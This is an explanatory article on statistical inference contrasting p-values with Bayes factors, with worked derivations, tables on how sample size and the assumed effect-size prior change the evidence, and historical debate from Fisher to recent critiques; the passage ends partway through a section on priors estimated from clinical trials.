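# Bayes factors and p-values: how sample size and assumed effect sizes change what a significant result shows

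## What a p-value measures and what readers want from it

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. The smaller it is, the worse the data fit the claim of no effect, and by convention researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Karl Pearson used such probabilities in 1900 to check how well a model fits data, and Ronald Fisher's handbook for research workers made the 5% threshold familiar from 1925 on. The threshold now matters a great deal to what gets published. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a text-mining study in which 96% of the biomedical abstracts from 1990 to 2015 that reported p-values contained at least one at or below 0.05.

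A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the same data were under one hypothesis than under a rival. It is also the factor by which the data should shift a person's odds between the two. A p-value doesn't measure this, though many people read it as if it did, and the gap between the two numbers depends heavily on the sample size and on which effects one expected to find.

### Two studies with the same p-value

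In one of the simplest tests, a researcher has n observations, such as the changes in n people's memory scores after a training course, and wants to know whether the true average change is zero. The standard deviation of the changes (the typical spread from person to person) is known to be 1.

The null hypothesis, H0, is the claim that the true average change is exactly zero. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is the claim that there is an effect, together with a statement of which sizes to expect. The effect size is the true average change measured in standard deviations, and Patra and Jha note that researchers conventionally regard 0.2 as small. Researchers can't observe the true effect, only the sample average, which varies from sample to sample. The standard error measures how much it varies. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes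 the estimate ten times as precise.

Dividing the observed average by its standard error gives the z-statistic, z. If H0 is true, z follows the standard bell curve centred on zero, and the p-value is the share of that curve lying at least as far from zero as the observed z, counting both directions. For z = 1.96 that share is 0.05. (Counting one direction only would halve it.)

Now suppose two researchers run this test, one with 50 observations and one with 5,000, and both get z = 1.96.

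| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (n) | 50 | 5,000 |
| Standard error (1/√n) | 0.141 | 0.0141 |
| Observed effect | 0.277 | 0.028 |
| z-statistic | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| p-value | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.055 |
| Power if the true effect is 0.2 | 29% | almost 100% |

The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the same kind of test would not reject at the 5% level, and in both studies it only just reaches zero. The estimated effect and the upper end of the interval are ten times larger in the small study than in the large one. The small study's estimate is somewhat above the conventional "small" effect, while the large study's is about a seventh of that conventional value. The American Statistical Association warned in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that any effect, however tiny, can produce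 a small p-value if the sample is large enough.

The last row of the table uses two more terms. The significance level, alpha, is the cut-off below which a researcher calls a p-value significant, usually 0.05. When H0 is true, the p-value in this test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of studies give a false alarm at the 0.05 level, whether they have 50 observations or 5,000. Power is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has some stated size, and it depends heavily on sample size. With a true effect of 0.2, the study with 50 observations would miss significance about 70% of the time, while the study with 5,000 would almost never miss it.

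A p-value depends on H0 and on every other assumption in the analysis, such as that the observations are independent, that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance, and that nobody picked this result out of twenty. A small p-value means that the data fit this set of assumptions badly, but the problem may lie in an assumption other than H0. For the two studies above, we assume the other assumptions hold, so only the true average is in doubt.

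### Fisher's measure and Neyman and Pearson's rule

Statisticians have disagreed for about ninety years over what a p-value is for. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) noted that a normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean one time in 20, and called it "convenient to take this point as a limit" when judging whether a deviation is significant. This was practical advice, and elsewhere in the book he treated P as a matter of degree. In a passage on the chi-squared statistic, which measures misfit between data and hypothesis, he wrote that a P between 0.1 and 0.9 gives no reason to suspect the hypothesis, that a P below 0.02 strongly indicates that the hypothesis fails to account for all the facts, and that 0.05 is a conventional line (reprinted in American Scientist's *In Defense of R. A. Fisher*).

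Fisher considered a smaller p-value stronger evidence against H0. He reasoned that if the p-value is very small, either something exceptionally rare has happened or the hypothesis is false. But he did not think one such result settled much. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, quote him as saying that a fact is established only when a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach significance. They also quote him as being happy to let others set the significance threshold at 2% or 1%.

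In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933) doubted that a test based on probability alone could give valuable evidence about any particular hypothesis. They discussed an old problem in which a group of stars lies closer together than chance would usually place them. They argued that the small probability of that arrangement does not by itself show that the stars form a system, because any exact arrangement has a probability of practically zero, so something improbable happens whatever the truth is.

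Neyman and Pearson's alternative was a "rule of behaviour". The researcher fixes a cut-off before seeing the data and rejects H0 whenever the test statistic passes it. This doesn't establish whether H0 is false in a particular case, but one can prove that someone who follows the rule will, in the long run, reject true null hypotheses no more often than the chosen rate. The second possible error is accepting H0 when it is false, and a good rule makes that as rare as possible for a given rate of the first. They compared the choice to a court weighing the conviction of an innocent man against the acquittal of a guilty one, and left the balance to the investigator. The concept of power comes from this theory. It requires an alternative hypothesis because how often a test misses an effect depends on the size of the effect.

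In Fisher's theory, the data from the two studies conflict with H0 to the same degree. Neyman and Pearson's theory gives a decision instead. A researcher who has set alpha at 0.05 rejects H0 in both studies, since z = 1.96 gives a p-value just under 0.05, and would have done the same had p been 0.0001. The 5% is how often the rule would reject a true H0 over many uses, and it doesn't measure the strength of either result.

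In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) strongly objected to the recasting of significance tests as "acceptance procedures," which he attributed to a set of misapprehensions. He argued elsewhere that decisions are final, while scientific opinion stays open to revision. He also saw no use for the second kind of error in a significance test, because the only expectations available there come from assuming that H0 is true. Textbooks later merged Fisher's theory with Neyman and Pearson's, usually without naming either. Hubbard and Bayarri argue that neither side would have condoned the merger.

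Fisher and Neyman differed less sharply than this contrast suggests. Fisher said it was usual for experimenters to ignore every result that misses the 5% standard, which sounds a lot like a rule. A post on the Error Statistics blog, *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015), calls the view that Neyman cared only about long-run behaviour "largely a fable", though one with some substance.

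*Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (Greenland, 2023) distinguishes two uses of p-values. A "divergence" p-value describes how far one data set lies from what a model predicts, while a "decision" p-value is used in a decision rule with known error rates. In simple problems, such as testing a single average, the two are the same number, which is partly why people confuse them. Greenland defends the first use, within limits. A divergence p-value captures one dimension of the evidence against a hypothesis, and a large one shows only that the data are compatible with H0, not that they support it. To make p-values easier to interpret, he prefers to convert them into "bits" of surprise. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, slightly more surprising than four heads in a row from a fair coin.

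### Why p = 0.05 is not a 5% probability that the null is true

Neither use gives most readers what they want. Cohen (1994) argues in *The earth is round (p < .05)* that people want to know how probable H0 is given the data, but the test gives them the probability of such data given H0. They want the former so badly that they mistake the test's result for it. A p-value can't be the probability that H0 is true, because its calculation starts by assuming that H0 is true.

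Getting to the probability of a hypothesis takes Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

P(H1 | data) / P(H0 | data) = [P(H1) / P(H0)] × [P(data | H1) / P(data | H0)]

or, in words,

**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor (BF10)**

The vertical bar means "given". The prior odds are the probability of H1 divided by that of H0 before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. BF10 is how many times more probable the data are under H1 than under H0. A BF10 above 1 favours H1 and one below 1 favours H0, so a Bayes factor, unlike a p-value, can provide evidence for H0.

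A p-value leaves out two ingredients of this rule: the prior odds and the alternative hypothesis. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) uses a coin example to show how much the alternative hypothesis matters. A fair coin comes up heads five times out of five one time in 32, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.031. If the alternative is a coin with heads on both sides, the result was certain under H1 and BF10 is 32. If the alternative is instead a tosser whose habits raise the chance of heads to about 51.5%, the data and p-value are the same, but BF10 is only about 1.2 and the tosses are close to worthless as evidence.

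If the fifth toss had come up tails, the p-value would have been 0.19, which conflicts mildly with the coin being fair. That tail would also have completely ruled out a two-headed coin. The p-value doesn't reflect this because its calculation doesn't involve the two-headed coin.

The prior odds matter as well. Suppose one coin in a million has two heads, and this coin came from a handful of change. Five heads in a row multiply the odds that it has two heads by 32, to about 1 in 31,000, so the coin is still almost certainly ordinary even though the p-value is significant.

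The same steps can be applied to the small study. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, analysed exactly this set-up: a normal average, a known standard deviation, 50 observations and z = 1.96. For H1 they assumed that true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which gives a BF10 of about 0.92. Someone who starts out considering an effect exactly as likely as no effect therefore ends with odds of 0.92 to 1 for an effect. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of an effect, 0.92/1.92 = 48%. The null therefore has a probability of 52% in this study, even though the p-value is 0.05.

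A reader who takes p = 0.05 to mean a 5% chance that the null is true is assuming posterior odds of 19 to 1 in favor of an effect. With even prior odds, that would require a Bayes factor of 19. Berger and Delampady thought that many users of p-values interpret them this way. Their own figure of 52% depends on the spread of effects they assumed, and a spread of 1 allows for some very large effects. Other assumptions give different Bayes factors from the same data. No assumption can turn the p-value itself into the probability of H0, because a person's prior odds can take any value without changing the p-value.

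If the two researchers were testing the same claim, a reader would bring the same prior odds to both studies, so any difference in how far each should change the reader's mind has to come from the Bayes factor. Both studies have z = 1.96 and p = 0.05, and it isn't obvious which gives the better reason to believe that there is an effect at all. The large study has a hundred times as much data, and people generally trust big studies more. But it found an effect of 0.028, very close to the zero that H0 predicts, while the small study's much less precise estimate was 0.277.

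## How a Bayes factor is computed from a test result

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under H1 to its probability under H0. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed it in a 1935 paper and in his book *Theory of Probability*. According to Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995), the statistician I. J. Good, who apparently coined the name, also credited Alan Turing with developing the method independently at about the same time.

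### Only the observed data count

In the coin example of Aust and colleagues, the one-sided p-value for five heads is 1/32 and the Bayes factor for a two-headed coin is 32. They call it a coincidence that one is the reciprocal of the other. Five heads is the most extreme result possible, so its p-value is just the probability of that result under a fair coin. With four heads and a tail, that probability is 5/32, or 0.16, but the p-value is 0.19 because it also includes the 1/32 for five heads. The Bayes factor uses only the probabilities of the result that occurred. For the tosser whose habits slightly favour heads, it is about 1.2 for five heads and about 1.1 for four heads and a tail.

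Jeffreys objected that p-values count results nobody observed. In a remark that Today in Science History reproduces, he complained that using them can mean rejecting a true hypothesis because it failed to predict things that never occurred. In the study with 50 observations, the p-value is an area under the bell curve, and almost all of that area covers values of z that the researcher did not get.

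The p-value is calculated by adding up area because any exact value of z has a probability of practically zero, as Neyman and Pearson pointed out about the group of stars. A ratio avoids this problem. The height of each hypothesis's curve at z = 1.96 measures how much probability lies close to that value, and the ratio of the two heights is an ordinary number even though both exact probabilities are practically zero.

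### From one effect size to many

Suppose H1 says that the true effect is exactly 0.2. With 50 observations, z then follows a bell curve centred on 0.2 × √50 = 1.41, and the height of this curve at 1.96 is 0.344. The H0 curve, centred on zero, has a height of 0.058 there. BF10 is 0.344/0.058, or 5.9. For any single effect size δ, the same division gives

BF10 = exp(z√n × δ − nδ²/2)

where exp means "e to the power of". Different effect sizes lead to very different Bayes factors from the same data:

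| True effect according to H1 | BF10 (n = 50, z = 1.96) |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.00001 |

A z of 1.96 is much more likely if the effect is 0.2 or 0.3 than if it is zero. But an effect of 1.0 would normally produce a z of around 7, so a z of 1.96 is far less likely if the effect is 1.0 than if it is zero.

Dienes and Mclatchie (2017) point out in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* that even researchers who enter one expected effect size into a power calculation rarely believe it is the only possible one. They argue that judging how well a theory predicted the data requires a probability for each effect size the theory allows, a distribution called the effect prior. The probability of the data under H1 is the average of the data's probability under each of these effect sizes, weighted by the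 effect prior.

As a crude example of the averaging, suppose H1 gives equal weight to effects of −0.5, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The Bayes factors for these four values are about 0, 0.02, 5.9 and 2.0, and they average to 2.0. If H1 also allows effects of −1 and 1, with equal weight on all six values, the average for the same data drops to 1.3, because a third of H1's prior probability is now on effects that the data practically rule out.

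Kass and Raftery stress that this is an average, not a maximum, so a hypothesis can't be judged by its best-fitting effect size alone. For statisticians who dislike assigning probabilities to effect sizes, Berger and Delampady offer a milder interpretation of the same arithmetic, in which the effect prior is merely a set of weights and the Bayes factor is a "weighted likelihood ratio".

### The formula for a bell-shaped effect prior

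A common prior for the true effect is a bell curve centred on zero, which makes positive and negative effects equally likely and small effects more likely than large ones. Its standard deviation is the prior spread, τ (tau). With τ = 0.5, about two-thirds of true effects would lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The average now has to run over infinitely many effect sizes, but there is a shortcut. If the true effect is δ, z follows a bell curve centred on √n × δ with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. Under H1, δ itself varies with variance τ², so the centre √n × δ varies with variance nτ². When two independent bell-shaped sources of variation add together, the result is another bell curve and the variances add. Under H1, z therefore has an average of zero and a variance of 1 + nτ². Under H0 the average is also zero, but the variance is only 1. The heights of the two curves at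 the observed z are:

height under H0 = 1/√(2π) × exp(−z²/2)

height under H1 = 1/√(2π(1 + nτ²)) × exp(−z²/(2(1 + nτ²)))

To get BF10, divide the height under H1 by the height under H0. The 2π cancels, and the exponents combine because 1 − 1/(1 + nτ²) equals nτ²/(1 + nτ²):

**BF10 = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]**

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, gives the same formula upside down, as evidence for H0.

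The exponential factor reflects H1's better fit to the result. It is never below 1 and grows very quickly as z moves away from zero, because H1 includes effects that would explain a large z and H0 doesn't. The factor (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) is a penalty for spreading the predictions widely. A curve several times wider has to be several times lower in the middle, so any particular result near zero is less probable under H1 than under H0. The sample size appears in both factors, which is why the study with 5,000 observations gets a different Bayes factor from the same z.

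For the study with 50 observations and τ = 0.5, nτ² is 12.5. The penalty is 1/√13.5 = 0.272, and the reward is exp(1.921 × 12.5/13.5) = 5.92. Their product, BF10, is 1.6.

The reward for fit multiplies the Bayes factor by almost six, but the penalty cancels most of that increase. Under this H1, z has a standard deviation of √13.5 = 3.7, and 95% of studies like this one would give a z between −7.2 and 7.2. A z of 1.96 is somewhat surprising under H0, but much of the probability under H1 is on results much larger than 1.96. With τ = 1 the penalty is larger, and the Bayes factor is 0.92, as it was under Berger and Delampady's assumptions earlier.

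Kass and Raftery also describe the Bayes factor as a comparison of forecasts, which makes the penalty easier to understand. One forecaster accepts H1 and predicts each of the 50 observations in turn, using the effect prior and the earlier observations. Another accepts H0 and makes every prediction from the same curve centred on zero. For each observation, both score the logarithm of the probability they gave to it. The H1 forecaster's total score minus the H0 forecaster's is the logarithm of BF10. The H1 forecaster's predictions are vague at first, which lowers the score until the data narrow them down. This interpretation doesn't require believing that either hypothesis is literally true.

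*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) derives the formula in another way. It assumes H1 and compares how plausible an effect of exactly zero was before and after the data. With τ = 0.5, the height of the effect prior at zero is 0.80. After the 50 observations, the updated curve for the effect is centred on 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and its height at zero is 0.50. Zero has therefore become less plausible by a factor of 0.80/0.50 = 1.6, the same value as before.

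The formula also works for other tests. *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (2024) calls it a "Bayesian z-test" and applies it to any estimate that is roughly normally distributed and has a standard error, such as a regression coefficient. In this version, τ² divided by the squared standard error replaces nτ², with τ in the same units as the estimate. The method treats the standard error as known exactly, which is rarely true, but the answer is often close enough for practical purposes. Readers of a published result can therefore compute a Bayes factor from the estimate, its standard error and a value of τ, though choosing τ is hard.

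### From the Bayes factor to a probability

Multiplying the Bayes factor by the prior odds gives the posterior odds, which can be converted to a probability. With a Bayes factor of 1.61, someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely has posterior odds of 1.61 to 1, so the probability of an effect rises from 50% to 1.61/2.61 = 62%. For someone who started with prior odds of 1 to 10, the posterior odds are 0.161 to 1, and the probability rises from 9% to 0.161/1.161 = 14%. They still disagree about how likely an effect is, but if they accept the same effect prior, they agree on how much this study should change the odds.

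The same calculation for other results from 50 observations, still with τ = 0.5, gives:

| z | p-value | BF10 | Probability of an effect, prior odds 1 to 1 | Probability of an effect, prior odds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 21% | 3% |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 30% | 4% |
| 1.645 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 49% | 9% |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 62% | 14% |
| 2.576 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 85% | 37% |
| 3.291 | 0.001 | 41 | 98% | 80% |

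A p-value of 0.10 barely changes either reader's estimate of the probability of an effect. At 0.01 the evidence is fairly good, but the sceptical reader still thinks an effect is less likely than not. That reader would need a Bayes factor of 190 to reach a 95% probability of an effect, ten times what a reader with even prior odds would need.

### Verbal scales

Jeffreys gave verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery later rounded his boundaries and raised the threshold for strong evidence. Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers kept roughly the original boundaries in their 2014 textbook but changed most of the labels, as Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* shows.

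| Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: bare mention | 1 to 3: bare mention | 1 to 3: anecdotal |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive | 3 to 10: moderate |
| 10 to 32: strong | 20 to 150: strong | 10 to 30: strong |
| 32 to 100: very strong | above 150: very strong | 30 to 100: very strong |
| above 100: decisive | | above 100: extreme |

All three scales put the small study's Bayes factor of 1.6 in the lowest class. They agree less on larger values, and a Bayes factor of 120 is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale but "strong" on Kass and Raftery's.

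These boundaries are conventions. Dudbridge (2022), in *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, compared four such scales and found that each author had appealed to personal experience. One of them, Richard Royall, imagined drawing balls from an urn that holds either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white. He called five black balls in a row "strong" evidence for the all-black urn, which is a Bayes factor of 2^5 = 32, the same as for five heads in a row from a suspect coin. Raftery (1996), in *Approximate Bayes factors*, preferred wider classes because, when he varied the effect prior within reason, the Bayes factor often crossed two of Jeffreys's boundaries but rarely more than one of his own.

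Dudbridge proposes replacing the adjectives with units. One unit is a Bayes factor of 3.73, which raises a probability of 50% to 79%. Beyond roughly that point, further evidence starts to change the probability much less. This scale is tidier, but it still depends on a decision about where a weak belief becomes a strong one. The small study provides about a third of a unit.

A more basic complaint is that no fixed scale can work, because the same Bayes factor can leave people with very different conclusions. Ten heads in a row give a Bayes factor of 1,024 in favour of a two-headed coin, which is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale. But with the earlier prior of one such coin in a million, the probability that the coin is two-headed is only 0.1%. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) objects to Jeffreys's scale with an example in which a closely related ratio reaches 1,000, and describes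 the evidence there as very weak. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, conclude that a Bayes factor above or below 1 shows whether the evidence is for or against a hypothesis, but that a posterior probability is needed to measure how strong the evidence is.

This seems to be a good argument against words like "decisive", which sound like verdicts on the hypothesis, but it is less convincing against the number itself. Ten heads multiply the odds by 1,024, and the coin is still probably ordinary only because the odds started so low. Kass and Raftery called their categories a rough statement about standards of evidence in science. They also noted a proposal that forensic evidence alone should decide a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. Researchers still use the labels with similar warnings. *Reviving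 Reflection-in-Action* (2026), a study of sketches and text as prompts for AI-supported design, prints a version of Lee and Wagenmakers's scale and cautions against treating its categories as hard thresholds.

In a passage that Aust and colleagues quote, Jeffreys wrote that even a threefold error in a Bayes factor would seldom make much difference to what a researcher does next.

### Evidence for the null

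Researchers sometimes want evidence for the null hypothesis. Kass and Raftery describe a molecular biology experiment in which the investigators suspected that an error-prone repair process caused certain mutations in a strain of *E. coli*. If they were right, two groups of bacteria would have the same mutation rate, which was the null hypothesis. The observed rates were about equal and the test did not reject it, but the investigators knew that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't measure how strongly the data support it.

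A large p-value alone doesn't show how strongly the data favour H0, because that depends on how rarely such a p-value would occur if H1 were true. An estimate can be non-significant because it is precise and close to zero, or because it is so imprecise that it would be consistent with almost any effect. A Bayes factor distinguishes these cases because it is well below 1 when the data are much more probable under H0 than under H1, and near 1 when they are about equally probable under both.

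Dienes and Mclatchie discuss two replications that show how p-values can mislead. One repeated an experiment in which people who had held a warm pack were more likely than people who had held a cold one to choose a treat for a friend over one for themselves. The replication, with 861 people, found a difference in the opposite direction, with a p-value of 0.062. For H1, Dienes and Mclatchie used half a bell curve that allowed only effects in the original direction and had a spread equal to the original estimate. BF10 was 0.04, so the data were about 25 times as probable under H0 as under H1, which is strong evidence for H0 even though the p-value only just missed significance against it.

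The Bayes factor in this example depends heavily on the assumed direction of the effect. A full bell curve with the same spread, which allows effects in both directions, gives a BF10 of about 0.6. The data count heavily against the claim that warmth makes people more generous, but they are weak evidence about whether it has an effect in either direction.

In the other replication, researchers tested whether recalling an unethical act makes a room seem darker. The original study found a difference of 13.3 watts in people's estimates of the room's brightness. The replication had 121 participants, enough for a planned power above 90%, and found a difference of 5.5 watts with a p-value of 0.87. Its standard error was about 32 watts, more than twice the original effect, and the half-bell-curve method gives a BF10 of about 0.97. The data are therefore almost no evidence for either hypothesis over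 the other, even though the p-value is much larger than in the warm-pack study.

Evidence for H0 also builds up more slowly than evidence against it. In the test with 50 observations and τ = 0.5, the best possible result for H0 is a sample average of exactly zero. The reward for fit then disappears, so BF10 equals the penalty, 0.27, which favours H0 by only 3.7 to 1. Even with an average of exactly zero, reaching 10 to 1 in favour of H0 would take 396 observations, whereas the original 50 are enough to reach 10 to 1 in favour of an effect if z is about 2.8 (a p-value of about 0.005).

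## How the assumed effect sizes change the Bayes factor

Earlier, the study with 50 observations had a Bayes factor of 1.6 with a prior spread of 0.5 and 0.92 with a spread of 1. The data were the same, and only H1 changed. The table below keeps z at 1.96 and n at 50 and varies the spread over a much wider range. The last column gives the share of the effect prior that lies within the study's 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 0.55.

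| Prior spread (τ) | BF10 | Share of effect prior between 0 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.24 | 2.1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

When the spread of assumed effect sizes is zero, H1 is the same claim as H0, so the Bayes factor is 1. As the spread grows, H1 starts to include effects near the observed 0.277, which predict the data better than zero does, and the Bayes factor rises. Past a certain point, a wider spread mostly adds effects that the data rule out, and the Bayes factor falls.

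The peak is easy to locate. Under H1, z has a variance of 1 + nτ², and the slope of the Bayes factor has the same sign as z² − (1 + nτ²). The Bayes factor therefore rises until the variance reaches z² and falls afterwards, with its peak at

**nτ² = z² − 1**

For z = 1.96 and 50 observations, the Bayes factor in favour of H1 peaks at a spread of 0.24. At this spread, a z of about 2 is an ordinary result under H1. If z is between −1 and 1, there is no peak, and every spread above zero favours H0.

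### Wasted predictions

Beyond the peak, the Bayes factor falls towards zero as the spread increases, because the reward for fit can't exceed exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 here, while the penalty keeps growing. Once the spread is large, making it ten times larger makes the Bayes factor about ten times smaller. The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed this out in a 1957 comment on a paper by Dennis Lindley. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the result holds whatever the data are. Even a z of 5, with a p-value below one in a million, favours H0 if the spread is above about 38,000 standard deviations. Nobody would choose that spread deliberately, but a "flat" prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely, in effect has an infinite spread.

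H1 spreads a fixed total of probability over possible effects, so putting more on effects far from the data leaves less for effects consistent with the data. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) uses the term "Occam factor" for the chance that an effect drawn at random from the prior is consistent with the data, which is roughly what the last column of the table shows. When the spread increases from 1 to 100, this chance falls about a hundredfold, and so does the Bayes factor.

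*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of a z between 1.96 and 2.56, which has a probability of about 2% under H0. If the effect sizes assumed under H1 have a spread of 100, the probability under H1 is about 0.03% for 50 observations.

People often choose a very wide prior to assume as little as possible. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result looks paradoxical only to someone who believes that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. A spread of 100 is a strong assumption, since it gives a probability of about 99% to an effect larger than one standard deviation. The habit of using very wide priors probably comes from estimation, where they do little harm. Changing the spread from 10 to 100 leaves the updated estimate of the effect at about 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.14, but changes the Bayes factor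 tenfold.

### When two spreads give opposite verdicts

For any z beyond 1 in either direction, the Bayes factor starts at 1, rises, and eventually drops below 1. Lovric calls the spread at which it returns to 1 the "flip point". Setting BF10 to 1 in the formula and writing k for nτ² gives

**(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Spreads below the solution favour H1 and spreads above it favour H0. For z = 1.96 the solution is k = 41.6, which for 50 observations means a spread of 0.91. The two Bayes factors of 1.6 and 0.92 came from spreads on either side of it.

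Every result that is significant at the 5% level has a flip point, because its z is beyond 1.96. Lovric's main example is a study with z = 2 and 50 observations. An analyst who chooses a spread of 0.8 gets a BF10 of 1.2 and concludes that the data favour an effect, while one who chooses 1.5 gets 0.68 and concludes that the data favour no effect.

His second example has the same numbers as the large study here, 5,000 observations and z = 1.96. The Bayes factor now switches to favoring the null at a spread of only 0.09. BF10 is 1.6 at a spread of 0.05, 0.14 at 0.707, 0.10 at 1 and 0.048 at 2. The highest value is 33 times the lowest.

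Lovric concludes that Bayes factors for a null of exactly zero may be less suitable as default measures of evidence than their supporters claim. Two Bayesians with different priors can disagree about which hypothesis the same data support, whereas everyone who runs the same test on those data gets the same p-value, even if they argue about what it means. He argues that this is more than the familiar sensitivity of Bayesian methods to the prior, because the direction of the evidence changes as well as its strength.

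The reversal in the first example is small. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 55% with one spread and 41% with the other, so neither analyst has learned much. A reversal also requires a much wider spread when the result is stronger. With 50 observations, the Bayes factor flips at a spread of 3.2 for z = 2.5 and 12.7 for z = 3, and either spread would be hard to justify in any field. The second example is more serious, because the same person would end up at 62% or 5%.

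But the two Bayes factors test different hypotheses. A spread of 0.05 means the true effect, if there is one, is almost certainly smaller than 0.15, while a spread of 2 means it is more likely than not to be larger than 1. An observed effect of 0.028 fits the first hypothesis reasonably well and the second very badly, so the Bayes factors should differ. Dienes and Mclatchie accept this because different theories make different predictions and a test should reflect that. Jeffreys thought it should be a platitude that "the answer depends not only on the observations but on the question", a remark Etz quotes in *Sunday Bayes* to explain a case of his own.

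Etz had twice reanalysed the results of a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. In the first analysis, H1 was that the true effect was close to the one in the original study, and roughly 20% of the replications favoured H0 by more than 10 to 1. In the second, which he did with Joachim Vandekerckhove, the possible effects under H1 followed a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 1, and none of the 72 replications favoured H0 that strongly. A replication that finds a tiny effect is strong evidence against the large effect in the original paper, but much weaker evidence against there being any effect, because a curve centred on zero includes tiny effects too.

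This reply deals with the charge of contradiction, but Lovric still has a good practical point. If a paper reports one Bayes factor from one default spread, the comparison it makes may not be the one its readers have in mind. For readers to check this, the paper needs to state the effect prior and preferably show how the Bayes factor changes over a range of spreads.

### Ways to choose an effect prior

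The most common default is a Cauchy curve, which looks like a bell curve but has much fatter tails, so it allows for very large effects. Jeffreys proposed one centred on zero with a scale of 1, which puts half of the probability on effects between −1 and 1. Two widely used programs, JASP and the BayesFactor package for R, now use a scale of 0.707 for comparing averages. A default requires no knowledge of the subject, and a researcher who always uses it can't be accused of adjusting the prior to get a particular answer. But the scale is hard to justify. Lovric quotes the statistician Christian Robert's complaint that it "has no particular reason to be set to 1". With z = 2 and 50 observations, the default of 0.707 gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, which favours neither hypothesis, while scales of 0.6 and 1 give about 1.1 and 0.77.

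Another default is the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as a single observation. In the running example, one observation has a standard deviation of 1 and so estimates the average with a standard error of 1, which makes this prior a bell curve with a spread of 1. The prior is appealing because its meaning is clear and even a small data set contains far more information than it does. But it gives a 42% probability to effects larger than 0.8 in either direction, which is optimistic in fields where 0.2 is a common finding.

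Instead of using a default prior, a researcher can derive one from the theory being tested. Dienes (2014) describes several simple ways to do this in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*. Suppose a researcher tests whether imagining a golf swing for 15 minutes a day improves the swing. Imagining is unlikely to help more than practising for the same time, so the researcher can use the measured benefit of real practice as an upper limit and treat all effects from zero to that limit as equally likely.

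If an earlier study suggests an effect of a certain size, Dienes recommends the half bell curve described earlier, with that size as its spread. Effects more than about twice the earlier estimate are then improbable, and small effects are more likely than large ones. Dienes and Mclatchie justify giving small effects more weight by pointing out that published studies tend to overestimate effects. They treat this method as a starting point that other researchers are free to dispute, and the dispute would be about what the theory predicts.

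Replacing a full bell curve with half a bell curve of the same spread can at most double the Bayes factor, because half of H1's probability no longer falls on effects with the wrong sign. If the result goes the wrong way, the Bayes factor can fall very low, as it did in the warm-pack replication. The researcher therefore has to choose the direction before seeing the data. According to Dienes, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 3 when the observed effect is about as large as expected, and a vaguer H1 would need a smaller p-value to reach the same Bayes factor.

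### Learning the effect prior from past trials

In fields with many past studies, researchers can estimate the distribution of effects instead of assuming it. The largest attempt, *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023), uses the main results of 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews of medical treatments.

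They worked with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error. Nobody can observe this ratio for a single trial, but each trial's z is equal to it plus random noise that follows the standard bell curve. The spread of the z-statistics across all the trials therefore reflects both the variation in true ratios and noise with a known variance of 1. They fitted a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, to the z-statistics and subtracted 1 from each variance. What remains is an estimate of how the true ratios are distributed:

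| Share of trials | Spread of the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.64 |

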